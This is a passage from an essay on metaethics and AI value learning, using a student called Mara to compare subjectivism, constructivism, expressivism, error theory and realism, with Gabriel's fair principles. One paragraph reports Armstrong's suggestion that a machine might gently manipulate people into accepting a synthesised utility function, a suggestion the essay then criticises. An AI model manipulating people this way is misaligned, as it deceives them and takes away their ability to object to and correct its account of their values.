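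Armstrong agreed with much of this, and said it was one reason he wrote of synthesising or constructing a utility function instead of learning it. The reader then worried about having to tell the public that humans have no actual preferences, so the machine will learn something adequate instead. Armstrong suggested the milder wording that humans have no actual *consistent* preferences, so the machine will look for a good approximation that covers their contradictions and uncertainties.

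The two statements differ on whether Mara's partial preferences exist before the procedure starts. On Armstrong's wording they do, since an approximation can be good or bad only if there is something for it to approximate. Only the consistent function that combines these preferences is new. On the reader's original wording, even the partial preferences depend on the model.

The argument from atoms doesn't show that Mara's preferences are features of our description rather than of Mara, although we can see them only in a coarse description. A single molecule has no temperature in the ordinary sense, and we describe a gas as warm only by ignoring most of the detail about its molecules. The gas is still warm, and a thermometer can be wrong about it. Mara's case differs because several coarse descriptions may fit her equally well but imply different preferences, whereas thermometers that work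 on different principles give the same reading, within a small error.

This suggests that the analysts discover some parts of the result and create others. The three ways of idealising Mara almost always gave the result that she would watch films on more than 2 evenings in 20, so it is reasonable to say that the analysts discovered this. The three ways gave different answers on whether she would study on most evenings, so anyone who reports a single figure has partly created it. On this question, a subjectivist should say that no answer is correct relative to Mara, at least until she decides, and a constructivist should say that her standpoint doesn't determine an answer.

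A helper also has to decide what to do if Mara rejects the result. Armstrong expected people to resist any account of their values that a machine gave them. He wrote that if we were confident the function was safe, we might want the machine to manipulate people gently towards accepting it. Another reader asked why the machine shouldn't let people object and change the function, since they would trust it less if they discovered the manipulation. Letting people object fits the idea of synthesis better. Mara's objection might be an error if there was a hidden fact about her values, but if the procedure partly made the answer, her objection is further evidence about what she values. Overriding it would then need a justification that the account itself can't provide.

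### Coherent but monstrous values

Most of Mara's values are harmless, so it is easy to accept them as authoritative for her. Gibbard imagined a harder case, an ideally coherent Caligula who knows all the facts, has no conflicting attitudes, and aims only to make other people suffer. In 2009, Street discussed this case and accepted her theory's implication that this Caligula has most reason to torture people.

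Part of Street's defence is that we underestimate how strange Caligula would be. Real cruel people usually have other attitudes, such as affection, fear or a wish for respect, that we could use to argue against their cruelty. Someone with no such attitudes would be more like an alien than a bad man, and our confidence that he must have a reason to stop may come from picturing an ordinary human being. On her theory, everyone else can still have excellent reasons to lock him up. Critics find this inadequate because they want to say that Caligula is mistaken as well as dangerous.

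Other non-realists would describe Caligula differently. A subjectivist agrees that torture is valuable relative to him, but adds that it is terrible relative to almost everyone else. An expressivist can say without qualification that he ought to stop, because this expresses the speaker's own attitude and doesn't imply that Caligula could reason his way to it. An error theorist holds that what he does is neither morally forbidden nor morally permitted. None of these three has to revise the psychological account of him. Smith, who expects all fully rational people to want the same things, would deny that such a person could be fully rational.

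The case is also a test of the methods of inference. An analyst who strictly follows Lewis's principles of humanity, which favour attributing attitudes that we would find reasonable, might describe Caligula as a kind man who keeps making mistakes. The analyst can avoid this by treating monstrous values as improbable rather than impossible. Suppose only 1 person in 10,000 values suffering for its own sake, and each cruel act is ten times as likely from such a person as from anyone else. If the acts are independent, the probability that the person we are observing has such values is about 9% after three acts and about 91% after five. An analyst who had ruled out those values in advance would stay at 0% however many acts they saw.

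Derek Parfit's milder case is a man who cares about his own pain except when it will come on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony on Tuesday to avoid slight discomfort on Wednesday. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) considers a version in which his preferences change at midnight, so that on Tuesday he regrets an operation he had arranged. His earlier and later selves then conflict, which makes his life as a whole incoherent even though each self may be coherent. Mara's plans and evening choices conflict in a similar but milder way, so a constructivist has to say whether her reasons follow from her standpoint tonight or from attitudes she holds over time.

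### From one person's values to another's duties

None of the four views implies that anyone else should act on the account of Mara. If quiet is valuable relative to her flatmate, he has a reason to want quiet. To conclude that Mara should turn off her film, we need a premise connecting his values to her reasons. Similarly, an accurate prediction that S, the patient in a vegetative state, would refuse tube feeding gives her doctors a reason to stop it only if they ought to respect what she would have chosen. Most doctors accept that they ought to, but they can't learn this from a model of S.

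We can often find the missing premise in the other person's values. Mara probably cares about treating her flatmate fairly, and if so, her own standpoint gives her a reason to turn the film off. That reason is only as strong as that concern. If she cares a little about fairness and a great deal about the film, a Humean constructivist can't say that she has misjudged the balance unless her other values imply that she has.

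Harman looked for the premise in agreements. He thought that people's moral duties to one another come from an implicit bargain, in which each intends to follow certain rules provided the others do. He used this to explain why most people think it worse to harm someone than to fail to help them. Everyone gains from a rule against harm, but rich and strong people would lose from a strong rule requiring help, so people settle on a strict rule against harm and a weak one about helping. On his view, Mara has a duty to keep quiet if she and her flatmate have an implicit agreement of this kind. An uncomfortable implication is that people with nothing to offer or withhold may have no place in the bargain.

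Korsgaard tries to do without such contingent facts in her Kantian argument. She argues that Mara can treat her aims as reasons only because she values her own humanity, meaning her capacity to set ends for herself. Consistency, Korsgaard argues, then requires Mara to value the same capacity in other people. Humeans accept at most the first step. On their view, Mara may value her own capacity to choose without valuing everyone's, just as she may value her own course without valuing everyone's.

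A rule for combining people's values can't supply the premise either. Normalisation sets how much each person's utility function counts once we have decided to count it. Anyone who includes the flatmate's utility function in the sum has already accepted that his values matter to what the household should do.

### If realists are right

A realist who thinks that people's values tend to track the truth can treat an account of Mara's values as imperfect evidence of what matters.

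Realists and non-realists have different reasons for adjusting an estimate of an unusual person's values. Combining Mara's record with data on similar students can give either of them a better estimate of what she wants. A realist who wants to know what is worth wanting has a reason to move the estimate further towards the average, because an unusual liking may be Mara's error. A non-realist has no such reason, because on their view there is nothing independent of her attitudes for her to be wrong about. Realists can also combine many people's values to learn what is worth valuing. If 101 people judge a question independently and each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right about 98% of the time. For a non-realist, the same majority shows only what most people value.

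Evolution may have given everyone the same bias, which threatens this use of majorities. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, give the example of a person who believes that baobab trees are native to Australia, then learns that someone gave them a pill designed to cause that belief. The belief might still be true, but the person no longer has grounds for it. Debunking arguments make a similar claim about values. Natural selection shaped our values by favouring whatever helped our ancestors reproduce, with no tendency to favour the moral truth. Such arguments can target one attitude, such as a taste for retribution, or all our values. Dale and Saad consider the global version less plausible, partly because accepting it would mean giving up so much.

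Street used this kind of argument in 2006 to support constructivism. If values depend on our attitudes, evolution could not have led us away from an independent truth, because there is none. Dale and Saad compare this with etiquette, which nobody tries to debunk by explaining where it came from. However, they doubt that non-realists are completely safe from debunking. Suppose someone believes that wasting food is always wrong, but would drop the belief on reflection after learning the evolutionary facts behind it. Those facts are evidence that the belief is false, according to a constructivism that appeals to informed reflection. People might also hold constructivism itself for bad reasons. Dale and Saad add that non-realism may make it easier to decide what to align AI with, but that this is no evidence that non-realism is true.

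Even if non-realism is true, it doesn't follow that people can't be wrong about their own values, since idealised subjectivism and constructivism both allow such mistakes. Some AI alignment researchers worry that their colleagues treat non-realism as settled. Those colleagues may then assume that people can't be mistaken about their values and conclude that a helper can safely give them whatever they ask for. A society may also drive its members' values to extremes. In imperial China, competition to show devotion to one's parents went so far that people admired children who cut off their own flesh to make a healing broth. The children presumably thought this was virtuous. A non-realist can call it a distortion only by appealing to other attitudes, perhaps those the children would have had without the competition.

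Acting on non-realism could do greater damage if it is false. A helper who made Mara's present values permanent would prevent her from discovering that they were wrong. Leaving her free to revise them would protect her against that, and non-realists also have a reason to do so, since her attitudes may change. Someone unsure about metaethics can therefore often act without settling it.

Agreement among reflective people would not settle whether moral realism is true. Suppose that everyone who thought carefully for long enough, under good conditions, came to value the same things. Realists could reasonably take this as support, but a non-realist would have three doubts. First, "carefully" and "good conditions" need definitions, and small changes in them might remove the agreement. Second, the people might simply share the same subjective values. Third, what seems self-evident to careful thinkers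 today might not have convinced equally careful thinkers in the seventeenth century. Agreement that survived large changes in method and starting point would be surprising, and would be good evidence that reflection leads people to particular values, but it would not show whether they had discovered moral truths or were just alike. Disagreement would not settle the question either, because a realist can hold that everyone is wrong, though non-realists find it hard to see what that could mean if the conditions for thinking were ideal.

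### Fair principles instead of true ones

Gabriel proposes that AI designers should look for fair principles instead of true ones. Even if someone discovered the true moral theory, he argues, they would have no reliable way to convince everyone else, since reasonable people hold conflicting beliefs about value. Building the theory into a powerful technology would impose it on people who reject it. He therefore asks which principles free and equal people could accept, and describes three ways to find out.

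The first is to look for an overlapping consensus, in which people accept the same principle for different reasons. Mara might agree to silence after eleven because she thinks it's fair, while her flatmate might agree because he wants to sleep. Gabriel suggests that human rights might have this kind of support worldwide. The second is John Rawls's veil of ignorance, behind which people choose principles without knowing their own beliefs or position. The third is social choice, which covers voting and the other methods of combining values described earlier.

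The veil doesn't always give a single answer. Suppose one rule for the living room is worth 9 to one flatmate and 1 to the other, and a second is worth 4 to each, on a scale that both accept. Someone who doesn't know which flatmate they will be could follow Harsanyi and choose the first rule, because its average value is higher (5 instead of 4), or follow Rawls and choose the second, because the worse-off flatmate gets 4 instead of 1. Gabriel tentatively suggests that people behind the veil would oppose large gaps between those who benefit from AI and those who lose from it, which is closer to Rawls.

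The proposal means we need to settle less in metaethics, but it assumes the moral premise that people are free and equal. Caligula would reject that premise, and no account of his values would give him a reason to accept it. Non-realists who accept the premise can adopt the proposal as an expression of what they value, and realists can adopt it because they think the premise is true. Mara and her flatmate could therefore agree on a rule for the living room without first agreeing about metaethics.

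### The views compared

| View | What the analyst has inferred | What could make the result wrong | What authority it has |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjectivism and relativism | What is valuable relative to Mara | A misreading of her attitudes or, on idealised versions, of those she would have if better informed | It settles what is better relative to her, and binds nobody else |
| Humean constructivism | The standpoint from which her reasons follow | A misreading of what she values, or a mistake about what follows from it | It gives her reasons, including some she hasn't noticed |
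| Expressivism | Her attitudes, described from outside | A misreading of her attitudes; whether those attitudes are themselves mistaken is a separate question | None until someone, Mara included, endorses it |
| Error theory | Facts about her psychology | Only ordinary factual errors, if the premises are conditional on her own standards | No moral authority, though it can guide her if she wants what it describes |
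| Realism | Fallible evidence of what is valuable | A misreading of her attitudes, or attitudes that don't track the truth | As much as her judgement is reliable, plus whatever respect for her choices requires |
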